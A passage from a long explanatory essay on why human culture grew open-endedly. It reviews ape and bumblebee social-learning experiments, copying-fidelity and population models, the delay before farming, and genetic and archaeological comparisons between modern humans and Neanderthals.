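If apes copy too poorly to preserve a skill that none of them could reinvent, every ape tradition should be something a single ape could discover alone. The psychologist Claudio Tennie and others call the set of skills an ape could discover this way the zone of latent solutions. On this view, a chimpanzee that sees others fishing for termites learns that there is something worth investigating, then works out the technique for itself.

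Human children can find many of the same solutions without being shown them. Reindl, Beck and colleagues (2016), in *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes’ tool-use behaviours*, turned 12 kinds of ape tool use into games. In one, a child could use a stick to get a sticker out of a tube. They tested 50 British and German children aged two to three and a half, giving them the tools but no demonstration. The children used the tool correctly in 66% of trials and got the reward in 32%. They repeatedly used the tool correctly in 11 of the games. The exception was cracking a nut with a hammer, which one child tried without success. The children also did better on games based on behaviour that is more widespread among wild apes.

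In *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, Neldner, Reindl and colleagues (2020) repeated the games with 151 children aged two to five from Bushmen communities in South Africa and from an Australian city. Children in both groups came up with all 12 behaviours, although nut-cracking counted if just one child in a group did it. The Australian children succeeded more often, so experience seems to affect even what children invent for themselves. Overall, young children's unaided tool use looks much like an ape's, as explanation C would predict. But adults might do much better, and the experimenters had already chosen a suitable tool for each problem.

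These experiments show that children can reinvent ape skills, but not that apes learn them without copying. Nut-cracking is the best candidate for a skill that apes do need to copy. In 2022 Kathelijne Koops and colleagues reported that wild chimpanzees in Guinea that did not already crack nuts did not start when researchers gave them nuts and stones.

Two experiments from 2024 challenged the assumption more directly. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts. To get them, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill over the next two months.

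Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues ran a similar test with bumblebees, which had to push one tab aside before they could push a second and reach sugar water. Bees without a trained demonstrator never managed this, even when given up to 24 days. The researchers trained a few demonstrators by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Of 15 bees that later foraged with a demonstrator, five learned both steps without the extra reward.

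Apes and even bees can learn a skill that they fail to invent, so this ability cannot by itself explain the power gap. It is less clear how often they do so in nature, because humans designed both puzzles and trained the first animals. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether the skill would survive for generations. The success rates also don't measure p, because the animals had many chances to watch and some may have had little interest in trying.

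Wild chimpanzees provide indirect evidence over a longer period. In another 2024 study, Cassandra Gunasekaram, Andrea Migliano and colleagues compared genetic signs of migration between chimpanzee populations with foraging behaviour at 35 sites. Populations with closer genetic links were more likely to share toolsets, which are sets of tools used in turn to get one food. The association was weaker for simpler behaviour. Young females usually move to a new group and may have carried complicated skills with them. The association would be hard to explain if every group could easily reinvent its toolsets, but it is still a correlation, and neighbouring populations may share environments as well as ancestors.

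### Accumulation with and without limits

Some animal traditions improve over generations. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning* describes cranes and hoofed mammals that had largely lost their migration routes by the time people reintroduced them to the wild. Later generations gradually regained routes, which became straighter and better suited to the landscape. Homing pigeons also improve their routes when experienced birds fly with inexperienced ones. Such improvement may not require much intelligence, since *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces the effect in simulated navigators without sophisticated communication or thought.

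In 2024 Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. A migration route can become straighter only until it is as direct as the landscape allows, whereas a person who can make rope can use it in a net, a bridge or a sail. Morgan and Feldman attribute this open-endedness to how people represent actions, which lets them plan long sequences in which one procedure serves as a step in another.

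In the third calculation, where p = 0.90, the stock of skills grows for many generations before it levels off. Finding some accumulation in chimpanzees or pigeons therefore would not show that they are above the threshold. That depends on whether the growth continues, which field studies lasting a few decades can hardly reveal. For humans, too, it is easier to show that culture has not yet reached a limit than to show that it has none.

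If Morgan and Feldman are right, more accurate copying would do little for an animal that could not combine what it had learned. Their proposal resembles Lind and Jon-And's, in which humans have a special memory for sequences. It is also more compatible with explanation B, the view that one new mental capacity created the gap, and it fits Lewis and Laland's finding that combining traits contributed more to cumulative culture than inventing simple ones.

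### Was fidelity what changed?

In the models, a small improvement in copying accuracy can turn a stock of skills that levels off into one that keeps growing. To show that this happened in human evolution, researchers would need to know how accurately our ancestors and other apes copied. In 2012 Lewis and Laland noted that nobody had measured how accurately different species typically copy, or even how accuracy differs between ways of learning. The toddlers' large lead over chimpanzees in social learning is consistent with more accurate copying in humans, but a test with three demonstrations can't show whether either species copied accurately enough for its skills to keep growing.

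Changes other than more accurate copying could also have started lasting growth. In the third calculation, raising b from 0.07 to 0.12 starts growth of 2% a generation while p stays at 0.90. A tradition needs less accurate copying when learners have more cultural parents, so apes that became more tolerant of onlookers might have crossed the threshold without copying any better. In Henrich's model, a larger network could have had the same effect.

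Experiments with people support several of these possibilities. Participants pass paper aeroplanes, baskets or solutions to puzzles along a chain, and researchers test whether later versions work better. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, improvement is more likely when participants can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or partly connected. Participants need not understand why a successful design works. But every participant already has a human brain and a lifetime of culture, so these experiments cannot show what started lasting cultural growth.

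Evolution may also not favour better copying at first, because a better copyist gains little if the others know nothing worth copying. Enquist and colleagues suggested in their 2008 model that greater individual creativity may therefore have come first and filled the population with useful behaviour. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) gives a related reason why cumulative culture is rare. Low-fidelity copying does well for simple traits and easy problems, and the conditions that favour accurate copying may be stricter or harder to meet.

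Accurate copying could also have developed partly through culture. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that people can improve a design over generations after seeing only the finished products, so culture may have been able to accumulate somewhat before our ancestors taught as people do now. Early traditions could then have favoured better teachers or helped people find better ways to teach. In that case, accurate copying would have been both a cause and a result of cultural growth, and the first change in the brain could have been too small to cross the threshold for lasting growth by itself.

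## Why did modern humans take so long to dominate?

Whatever allowed human culture to keep growing was slow to show results. The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. According to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, these people had faces much like ours and brains within the modern size range, but their braincases were longer and less round. Later members of the species left Africa several times. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* lists arrivals in Europe about 210,000 years ago, in south-western Asia by 177,000 and in China between 100,000 and 80,000. None of these groups left detectable ancestry in people alive today.

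Modern humans' lasting spread out of Africa began between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and industry about 250 years ago, so farming covers the last 4% of the species' history and industry the last 0.1%. If human power came directly from brain size, it should have appeared when the species did, about 300,000 years ago.

### The elasticity through time

The elasticity in the first section compared today's humans with today's chimpanzees, but the same formula gives very different answers for earlier dates. The human figures below from 10,000 BC to 1950 are the lowest and highest published estimates collected by the U.S. Census Bureau. Nobody knows how many people lived 100,000 years ago, so the first row assumes as many humans as there are chimpanzees now. Past chimpanzee numbers are also unknown and were probably higher than today's, so the last column shows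 the effect of assuming a million chimpanzees.

| Date | Humans | Elasticity, 250,000 chimpanzees | Elasticity, 1 million chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 250,000 (assumed) | 0 | −1.3 |
| 10,000 BC | 1–10 million | 1.3–3.4 | 0–2.1 |
| AD 1 | 170–400 million | 5.9–6.7 | 4.7–5.5 |
| 1750 | 629–961 million | 7.1–7.5 | 5.9–6.3 |
| 1950 | 2.4–2.6 billion | 8.3–8.4 | 7.1 |
| Today | 8 billion | 9.4 | – |

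The brain ratio is 3 in every row, but the elasticity climbs from around zero to above 9. About 2 points of that rise came after 1750, when human brains were not growing. The elasticity therefore depends not only on the brain but also on what people knew, how they got their food and how much time had passed.

The pattern is similar by weight. *Circling the drain* puts the human population 11,000 years ago at about 4 million. At an average of 50 kg each, they weighed 200,000 tonnes, or about 0.2% of the weight of all land mammals at the time. Humans now make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, and wild mammals only 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that as recently as the 1850s, humans and their domestic mammals together weighed only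 about as much as wild mammals, roughly 200 million tonnes each.

### Power before farming

Measured by territory, humans had gained most of their lead over chimpanzees before they began farming. Hunter-gatherers had reached southern Europe by 46,000 years ago, high northern latitudes by 32,000 and North America by about 16,000, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. If people 12,000 years ago occupied only 100 million square kilometres, two-thirds of the world's land, the elasticity of range was already 3.3, compared with 3.7 today.

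Modern humans may also have changed the places they reached. Our World in Data reports that the total weight of land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. Many of the largest species died out in Australia and the Americas after people arrived, but the climate changed over the same period, and researchers still disagree about how much of the loss hunting caused. The tonnages are also uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that Anthony Barnosky, who produced the early estimate, described his inputs only as the most reasonable ones available, and that later users have largely ignored the uncertainty.

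Still, humans were already unusual when they numbered a few million, since they may have helped to remove a quarter of the world's land mammals by weight. The puzzle is why they took some 250,000 years to spread permanently beyond Africa, and why their numbers stayed so low for so long after that.

### A late change in the brain

The archaeologist Richard Klein offers the simplest answer, that people before about 50,000 years ago looked modern but did not yet think as we do. He argues that a genetic change around then improved their brains, perhaps by making fully modern language possible, and that art, better weapons and the spread across the world soon followed. This is a version of explanation B, in which one new mental capacity created the power gap. It removes the delay by placing the decisive change just before the expansion.

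FOXP2 once looked like the gene Klein's hypothesis required, but larger samples did not support a recent selective sweep there. Human ancestry also makes a recent mutation less likely. In 2017 Carina Schlebusch and colleagues estimated that the ancestors of some southern African hunter-gatherers began to separate from those of other living people between 350,000 and 260,000 years ago. All living populations have the same basic abilities, so a mutation that produced them 50,000 years ago would have had to spread through groups that had long been partly isolated. That is possible, because these groups continued to mix at times, but the simplest explanation is that the abilities are older than the separation.

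The best physical evidence for a late change is the brain's shape. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, used X-ray scans to reconstruct the inside of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls. The early, elongated shape gradually became rounder and entered the present-day range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. In each person, the rounding happens before birth and in early infancy, when much of the brain's wiring forms, so Neubauer and colleagues think that genes affecting early brain development changed over this period.

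This weakens any claim that the brain stayed exactly the same for 300,000 years. However, the dates are less precise than they seem. The sample had four skulls from 120,000 to 115,000 years ago and then none until 36,000 years ago, according to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018). The last part of the change falls almost entirely within that gap, so it is impossible to tell from the scans whether it was slow or sudden. It is also unknown whether a rounder brain thinks better than a longer one of the same size.

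Dating the improvement earlier, to about 100,000 years ago, creates a different problem. It would explain the beads, engravings and other signs of modern behaviour that appeared at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago. But *The acheulean handaxe* notes that many of them vanished between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and returned later. People presumably did not lose the genes and then regain them.

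### A patchy record in Africa

Archaeologists use the term "behavioural modernity" for a set of habits they once thought had appeared together, including symbolic art, ornaments, bone tools, fishing and long-distance trade. The idea of a sudden revolution came largely from European sites, where the evidence changes sharply after modern humans arrived. In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The revolution that wasn't* that the change looked sudden because of where archaeologists had dug. In Africa, they wrote, the same habits had appeared piecemeal over more than 200,000 years, and migrants later carried them into Europe together.

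Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, agree that there was no revolution, but they also doubt that innovations built up gradually. Their review of African sites found that innovations appeared at different times in different regions and lasted for different lengths of time, with long periods of little change. They found no date at which the full set was in place, and the pattern did not fit a simple change in the brain. They think people with similar mental abilities expressed them differently depending on the size of the population, how it was divided into groups and how often the groups met.

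Neanderthals shared some of these habits. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* mentions pigments, pierced beads and burials associated with them, which makes such finds weaker evidence of a new kind of mind.

The patchy archaeological record fits the idea that skills often died out with the small groups that held them. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because archaeologists have excavated little of Africa. A habit can seem to vanish for 10,000 years because nobody has dug in the right place. A lack of artifacts also doesn't show a lack of ability. Many recent hunter-gatherers made few lasting ornaments, and nobody infers that they lacked the capacity for symbols.

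### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone survives far better than beads or bone, so it allows a longer comparison. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) breaks down the making of stone tools into separate steps. Striking flakes from a pebble takes few steps, while shaping a stone so that the next blow releases a flake of a planned form takes many.

An Arizona State University study estimated how complicated a tool could become without cumulative culture. It counted the steps in tools that chimpanzees and other primates use, in stones chipped by inexperienced people in experiments, and in stones flaked at random. The limit was about six steps. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges.

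| Period | Steps per manufacturing sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 million years ago | 1–6 |
| 1.8 million–600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, long before the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils and possibly before the split from Neanderthals. Separate evidence for the same broad period comes from experiments, cited in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, in which modern people struggled to learn how to make later stone tools, or how to fix a stone to a handle, just by watching.

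The method probably gives the latest date at which cumulative culture could have started. Knowledge of plants, hides or wooden tools could have accumulated earlier without leaving a trace in stone, and a tradition can improve without adding steps. *Complexity and technological evolution* questions whether rising complexity should be treated as the sign of cumulative culture. The baseline for what people can do without culture may also be too high, because modern beginners have seen knives and hammers all their lives and may do better than people who had not. A lower baseline would make the date earlier still.

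If the 600,000-year estimate is roughly right, culture accumulated very slowly for most of that time. The most complicated toolmaking sequences went from 7 steps to 18 in about 24,000 generations, an average growth of 0.004% a generation. In the previous section's example, the group that had crossed the threshold increased its stock of skills by 2% a generation. Toolmaking steps and skills are different measures, but the gap between the two growth rates is so large that crossing a threshold for accumulation cannot by itself explain the last 12,000 years.

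It also suggests a way to reconcile this early date with the view of Scerri and Will, who think the human population took many millennia to become large and connected enough for culture to keep accumulating. Early cultures may have accumulated skills only up to a limit, and lasting growth may have begun much later. Richerson and Boyd similarly write in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* that the capacity for cumulative culture evolved over several hundred thousand years, before large societies appeared.

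### More people and more contact

In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed that low population density explained the delay. They extended Henrich's model, in which larger groups preserve harder skills, to many small groups linked by migration. In their simulations, denser populations and more movement between groups raised the level of skill people could sustain. They estimated from genetic data that sub-Saharan Africa reached the same density about 100,000 years ago that Europe reached about 45,000 years ago. Signs of modern behaviour become common in each region at around those dates, so a change in the brain would be unnecessary to explain them.

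The result depends on Henrich's assumption that exceptionally successful learners are fairly common. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports Alexander Bentley and Michael O'Brien's objection that the results might be different if skill followed a bell curve. Going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 improves the expected best result by about 1.8 standard deviations under Henrich's assumption, but by only 0.6 under a bell curve. A larger population still helps under a bell curve, but a group would need to be far larger to get the same benefit.

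The evidence from recent societies is also mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found richer toolkits in larger populations, but earlier tests had given conflicting results. The causation could also run in either direction, because better tools feed more people.

Population size may matter less than patterns of contact between people. In the simulations in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, separate populations develop their own skills, and migrants bring those skills together. Some combinations let the land support more people, who then produce more inventions. When migration is rare, the gains can be temporary, which resembles the pattern in Africa, where innovations appeared and then faded. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* adds that a large population can behave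 like a small one if everyone learns from a few teachers.

There is genetic evidence for one possible case of contact. Southern Africa has the best early evidence of symbolic behaviour, from 100,000 to 70,000 years ago, but the population that settled the rest of the world expanded in eastern Africa. *A dispersal of Homo sapiens from southern to eastern Africa* found signs of a migration from south to east in DNA inherited through mothers. The migration took place soon after 70,000 years ago, when the climate between the two regions was unusually wet. The migrants might have brought their skills with them, though DNA cannot show what they knew.

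The most thorough recent test looked at where people could live. In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) matched 479 dated layers from African sites, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, to reconstructions of the local climate and vegetation. They then compared a statistical model in which people always preferred the same conditions and moved only when the climate shifted with one in which their preferences could change. Because later sites survive better, the team thinned them out at random and repeated the analysis 100 times. The model with changing preferences was clearly better in 91 of the runs.

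From about 70,000 years ago, people made more use of forests and deserts. The range of habitats they used widened until about 50,000 years ago, when the lasting spread out of Africa began, and widened again from about 29,000 years ago. Earlier migrants had left Africa during wet periods, when the route through Arabia was green, and may have been less able to cope when conditions changed. Hallett and colleagues do not attribute the wider range to any single invention or jump in intelligence. They suggest that it brought more groups into contact, but caution that the total population need not have grown, since deserts support few people.

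This record is thin before 78,000 years ago, with at most about eight dated layers for each time step. Eslem Ben Arous, Eleanor Scerri and colleagues reported in 2025 that people had lived in wet tropical forest in Ivory Coast about 150,000 years ago. At least some early humans could therefore already live in such places, and people later did so more widely. This fits the spread of knowledge better than a new ability, and it makes population and contact the most convincing explanation of the first long delay, though nobody has measured either directly.

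### A climate that ruled out farming

The second delay lasted about 40,000 years, from the spread out of Africa to the first farms. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) attribute this delay to the climate. Ice cores from Greenland and mud from the sea floor record large climate swings during the last ice age, some of which began within decades. Off California, the water temperature varied by about 8°C, compared with 2°C since the ice age ended. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Plants also grew less because the air contained only about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide. This had risen to about 250 by the time the climate settled 11,600 years ago.

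Farming takes many generations to develop because people have to find suitable plants, balance their diet and reorganise their year around the harvest. In an unstable climate, a crop that did well for twenty years might fail for the next twenty, so gathering many wild species was safer. Once the climate settled, communities in several parts of the world began to farm independently within a few thousand years of one another. This close timing is the best evidence for the theory, because separate peoples are unlikely to have had the same idea at the same time by chance, and they could not all have had the same mutation.

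The main rival explanation is that population growth forced people to farm. Richerson and colleagues reply that populations grow too fast for this to explain when farming began. A group growing at 1% a year multiplies about 20,000-fold in a thousand years, so hunter-gatherers would have filled the land and needed more food long before 11,600 years ago.

The Natufians provide a finer test of the theory. They lived in villages in the eastern Mediterranean about 14,500 years ago and gathered wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned between 12,900 and 11,600 years ago, they went back to a more mobile life, as the theory predicts. But some archaeologists think hardship during this cold spell drove the first attempts at cultivation. The two accounts differ on whether people first planted crops before or after the climate settled, which is hard to determine because radiocarbon dates are unusually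 imprecise for those centuries.

The previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, is the hardest case for the climate theory. Carbon dioxide was high for about 20,000 years, and some records indicate 10,000 years of stable weather, but nobody farmed. In 2001 Richerson and colleagues thought that people in that period were probably incapable of farming, both mentally and culturally. The mental explanation looks weaker after later archaeological finds in Africa. The cultural explanation is still reasonable, because people without grindstones, storage and a detailed knowledge of seeds would have had much to develop before they could farm. Climate therefore seems to have set the earliest date at which farming could succeed, while accumulated knowledge determined which people were ready to farm.

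### Can steep returns survive the delay?

A defender of steep returns can accept all of this and reply that the returns came slowly at first, as they do with compound interest. On this view, if a change in the brain made later growth possible, all of that growth, including farms and factories, counts as a result of the change, and 100,000 years ago is too early to measure the returns.

The population figures do not fit compounding at a fixed rate. Growth from 250,000 people 300,000 years ago to 4 million when farming began would average 0.001% a year. The average has been about 0.06% since then, and about 0.8% since 1750. This large rise in the growth rate came with no comparable change in the brain.

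Defenders of the argument have a better reply, based on a model that the economist Michael Kremer developed in 1993. The model assumes that more people have more ideas and that ideas let the land feed more people, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the process lasts 300,000 years, the first doubling takes 150,000 years and the second 75,000. After ten doublings, the population is about a thousand times as large and only about 300 years remain. The model therefore predicts a very long period of slow growth followed by very rapid growth, even if the brain never changes again.

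The model fits the population record only loosely. Based on the U.S. Census Bureau's ranges, population grew by roughly 0.06% a year between 5000 BC and AD 1 and hardly any faster between AD 1 and 1750, although there were many times more people by then. Plagues, wars and shortages of land slowed growth. But the model shows that a long delay before humans dominated doesn't prove that the return to intelligence was small.

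This defence relies partly on explanation C, because the growth in Kremer's model comes from a population that shares ideas, and the brain's role is to make that sharing possible. The size of the return then depends on when one measures it, how many people are in contact and whether the climate allows farming. An observer 100,000 years ago could not have predicted from the weights of human and chimpanzee brains that humans would reach a population of 8 billion.

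## What do Neanderthals and other extinct humans show?

Humans and chimpanzees have been evolving separately for six million years, so many differences between them could explain why humans are so much more powerful. Neanderthals are a closer comparison, because their ancestors separated from ours only about 500,000 to 600,000 years ago and their brains were about the same size as ours, at roughly 1,200 to 1,700 cubic centimetres. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. *Homo sapiens* had reached southern Europe by 46,000 years ago, and Neanderthals disappeared from the fossil record about 40,000 years ago, according to *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain*.

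Neanderthals had human-sized brains but not human power, so if they lacked something important, it was not brain size. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) cites estimates of 5,000 to 70,000 Neanderthals, fewer than the number of chimpanzees alive today. Even the highest estimate, compared with 250,000 chimpanzees, gives an elasticity of population with respect to brain size of about −1.2.

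### How few protein changes separate us

Mora-Bermúdez, Kanis and colleagues (2022), in *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors in modern human than Neanderthal*, estimated that about 100 amino acid changes spread to essentially all modern humans after the split from Neanderthals. Trujillo, Rice and colleagues (2021), in *Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids alters neurodevelopment*, counted 61. Thousands of such changes separate all humans from chimpanzees.

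The list of protein changes thought to be shared by all modern humans keeps shrinking as geneticists sequence more people. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, searched the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about half a million volunteers. They checked 37 positions where all modern humans supposedly had the new version of a protein. At least one person carried the archaic version at 17 of them, leaving 20.

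A short list of differences does not prove that the two kinds of human were nearly identical. At many places in the genome, the copies in living people trace back to an ancestor older than the split, so no later mutation there can have reached everyone. Interbreeding also brought back some archaic versions. A person of Eurasian descent typically has 1–2% Neanderthal ancestry, according to *The Neanderthal population history and the introgression landscape*. As a result, many of the differences are in how common a version is. Changes to DNA switches may also matter as much as changes to proteins, according to *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development*. Proteins are easier to test, though, and the best-known experiments concern them.

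### TKTL1, NOVA1 and dividing cells

TKTL1 is a protein in the stem cells of the fetal cortex, and its level is highest in the future frontal lobe. The modern human version differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans* (2022), Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues added each version to the developing brains of mice and ferrets. The modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, progenitor cells that produce many neurons, but the Neanderthal version did not. Human brain organoids edited to carry the Neanderthal version made fewer of these cells and fewer neurons. Although nobody knows how many neurons Neanderthals had, Pinson concluded in *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals*, an account from their institute, MPI-CBG, that modern humans have more in the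 frontal lobe.

In *Comment on Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex*, Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023) objected that some living people have the supposed Neanderthal version of TKTL1. In *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, Pinson, Maricic and colleagues (2023) replied that this was already known and that these people show no obvious effects. They said their experiments concerned the developing brain, and that any consequences for the adult brain were "another question".

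To address that question, Molz and colleagues looked in the UK Biobank and found 62 carriers of the archaic version. Sixteen were men who had only that version, since the gene is on the X chromosome and men have one copy. Five carriers had had brain scans, and the area and thickness of their frontal lobes were mostly within the middle half of the range for 2,145 matched people without the variant. The team also compared the education of nine men with the archaic version to that of others, and four of the nine had a college or university degree.

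These samples are far too small to rule out a modest effect, and the developing brain might compensate for a shortage of progenitors. But if this one amino acid had been a major cause of modern human intelligence, at least some of these men should have shown obvious effects from lacking it.

NOVA1 affects splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin a gene's message before making a protein. Trujillo and colleagues put the archaic version into human stem cells and grew cortical organoids from them. The organoids were smaller and bumpier than usual, the activity of 277 genes changed, and the neurons' connections and electrical signals differed. *Comment on "Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids"* (2021) argued that the editing had deleted one copy of the target DNA in some cell lines, which could have caused the same effects. In *Response to Comment on "Reintroduction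 of the archaic variant of NOVA1"* (2021), Herai, Szeto and colleagues answered that they could confirm only one of the alleged alterations in the laboratory.

In *Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust*, geneticists repeated the original procedure and found an abnormal number of copies of the gene in 69% of the edited cell lines they checked. Their own method reduced this to 3%, and the organoids they grew with it had a normal shape and size, unlike those in the 2021 study. They used different stem cells, so this isn't an exact repeat, but it makes the 2021 result doubtful. Some of the same researchers also disagreed about TKTL1. Herai and Muotri, who had helped write the NOVA1 study, challenged the TKTL1 finding, while Tomislav Maricic, who challenged the NOVA1 finding, helped defend the one on TKTL1.

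Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) did the reverse experiment in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, giving mice the modern human version. The mice developed normally, but 720 splicing events changed, including some in four of the 22 genes that a standard catalogue links to vocal behaviour. When separated from their mothers, the modified pups called about as often as unmodified pups but made more of some high-pitched calls. When adult males courted females, their highest calls varied more in pitch.

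Mother mice showed no preference between recordings of the two kinds of pup, and the edited mice did no better on tests of movement or spatial memory. Tajima and colleagues suggest that the change may have contributed to spoken language. Molz and colleagues call such a link speculative until someone tests the speech of people with the archaic version, who are extremely rare. Tajima's team found that version in six of 650,058 human sequences. They also estimated that natural selection favoured the modern version by about 0.08% a generation, a small advantage that is still useful over thousands of generations.

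The work on cell division by Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues has drawn less dispute. Before a cell divides, it lines up its chromosomes in a stage called metaphase, and a longer metaphase gives it more time to attach them correctly. In mice, changing three amino acids in the proteins KIF18a and KNL1 to the modern human version lengthened metaphase in the stem cells of the cortex from 4.6 to 5.8 minutes. In human organoids, changing the same amino acids to the archaic version shortened it from 9.2 to 7.0 minutes.

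In both experiments, cells with the archaic version left chromosomes behind in just over 2% of divisions, compared with about 1% for cells with the modern version. The timing result is solid, but the error rates are less certain because they depend on 24 faulty divisions out of 1,480. Adult mice with the modern version had a normal cortex, with the usual number of neurons in the layers examined, so fewer errors may make a brain more reliable without making it larger or cleverer.

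None of these experiments shows that Neanderthals thought less well than we do. As with chimpanzees, the effects are easiest to see in dividing cells and hardest to find in behaviour. Molz and colleagues suggest testing groups of changes together, because many small effects could add up to a difference that testing one gene at a time would miss. The two amino acid changes in FOXP2 would not explain such a difference, because Neanderthals had them too.

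### Fire, glue, graves and ornaments

Archaeology gives more direct evidence of what Neanderthals could do. In December 2025, a team led by the British Museum reported that people at Barnham, in eastern England, had made fire about 400,000 years ago. According to PBS's *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025), the finds included baked clay, flint handaxes shattered by heat and two fragments of iron pyrite. Striking pyrite against flint makes sparks. Until then, the oldest evidence of this technique came from Neanderthals in northern France about 50,000 years ago, according to Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*.

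Many older sites have traces of fire, but people could have collected it from wildfires, which requires less knowledge than making it. In University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025), the archaeologist Nick Ashton credits early Neanderthals with understanding the properties of flint, pyrite and tinder. The evidence for repeated burning is good, but the pyrite is less conclusive evidence of fire-making. Metcalfe (2025), in *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making*, says only that it "could have been used" to make sparks. The site preserved no human bones, so the team attributes the fires to Neanderthals based on a skull of about the same age with Neanderthal features, found at Swanscombe in Kent.

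Fire also makes glue possible (Nature Asia, 2025). Stone flakes from Italy that are about 200,000 years old still have birch tar on them. It is well established that Neanderthals used birch tar, but it is unclear how much skill they needed to make it. In 2019 Patrick Schmidt and colleagues showed that tar collects on a stone when birch bark burns beside it, so someone could have discovered it by accident. In 2023 Schmidt's group compared the chemistry of two Neanderthal pieces from Königsaue in Germany with tar made by several methods. The pieces best matched tar made by heating underground with little air, which takes more steps. If the group is right, Neanderthals had probably improved on a simpler technique, which would be an example of cumulative culture in a species that died out.

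Most archaeologists accept that Neanderthals sometimes buried their dead. Several caves contain fairly complete skeletons, including those of small children, and scavengers would usually have scattered the bones if the bodies had been left unburied. The evidence for ritual is weaker. Some archaeologists once took pollen around a skeleton at Shanidar, in Iraq, as a sign that mourners had laid flowers there, but burrowing animals or bees could have brought the pollen in.

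Evidence of ornaments and art is also mixed. Eight eagle talons from Krapina, in Croatia, have cut marks and signs of wear and are about 130,000 years old, long before *Homo sapiens* settled in Europe. They may have been jewellery, but they were not found strung together. Pendants from the Grotte du Renne, a cave in France, look more convincing, but they may have come from a later layer left by *Homo sapiens*. Some paintings in Spanish caves lie under mineral crusts dated to more than 64,000 years ago, which would mean Neanderthals painted them, but other specialists dispute the dates.

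This record counts against the simplest form of explanation B, in which only *Homo sapiens* acquired a new capacity for planning or symbols. Neanderthals seem to have had both to some degree. But ornaments are rare in hundreds of thousands of years of Neanderthal history and common at many *Homo sapiens* sites after 45,000 years ago. That could mean Neanderthals had less capacity for symbols, or that there were too few of them to sustain the practice of making ornaments and leave many traces.

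### What each explanation of the replacement assumes

The explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance require quite different things to be true. The table gives each one in its simplest form.

| Explanation | Were *Homo sapiens* better thinkers? | Did they outnumber Neanderthals? | Did the two compete for land? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive advantage | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Larger or better-connected population | No | Yes, or had more contact between groups | Yes |
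| Inbreeding in small groups | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Absorption by interbreeding | No | Yes | No |
| Migration and chance | No | Not if migration went one way | Yes |

The case for a cognitive advantage rests mainly on what happened after modern humans replaced Neanderthals. In many places population density rose two- to tenfold, people settled land that had been empty, and tools and art became more elaborate. Kolodny and Feldman accept these facts but question whether the new culture came before the replacement. In south-western Asia, the two species used indistinguishable tools until the replacement. In Siberia, East Asia and Australia, the full set of new habits appeared 10,000 to 20,000 years after it. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the new culture may have been partly a result of the replacement, stimulated by contact between the species.

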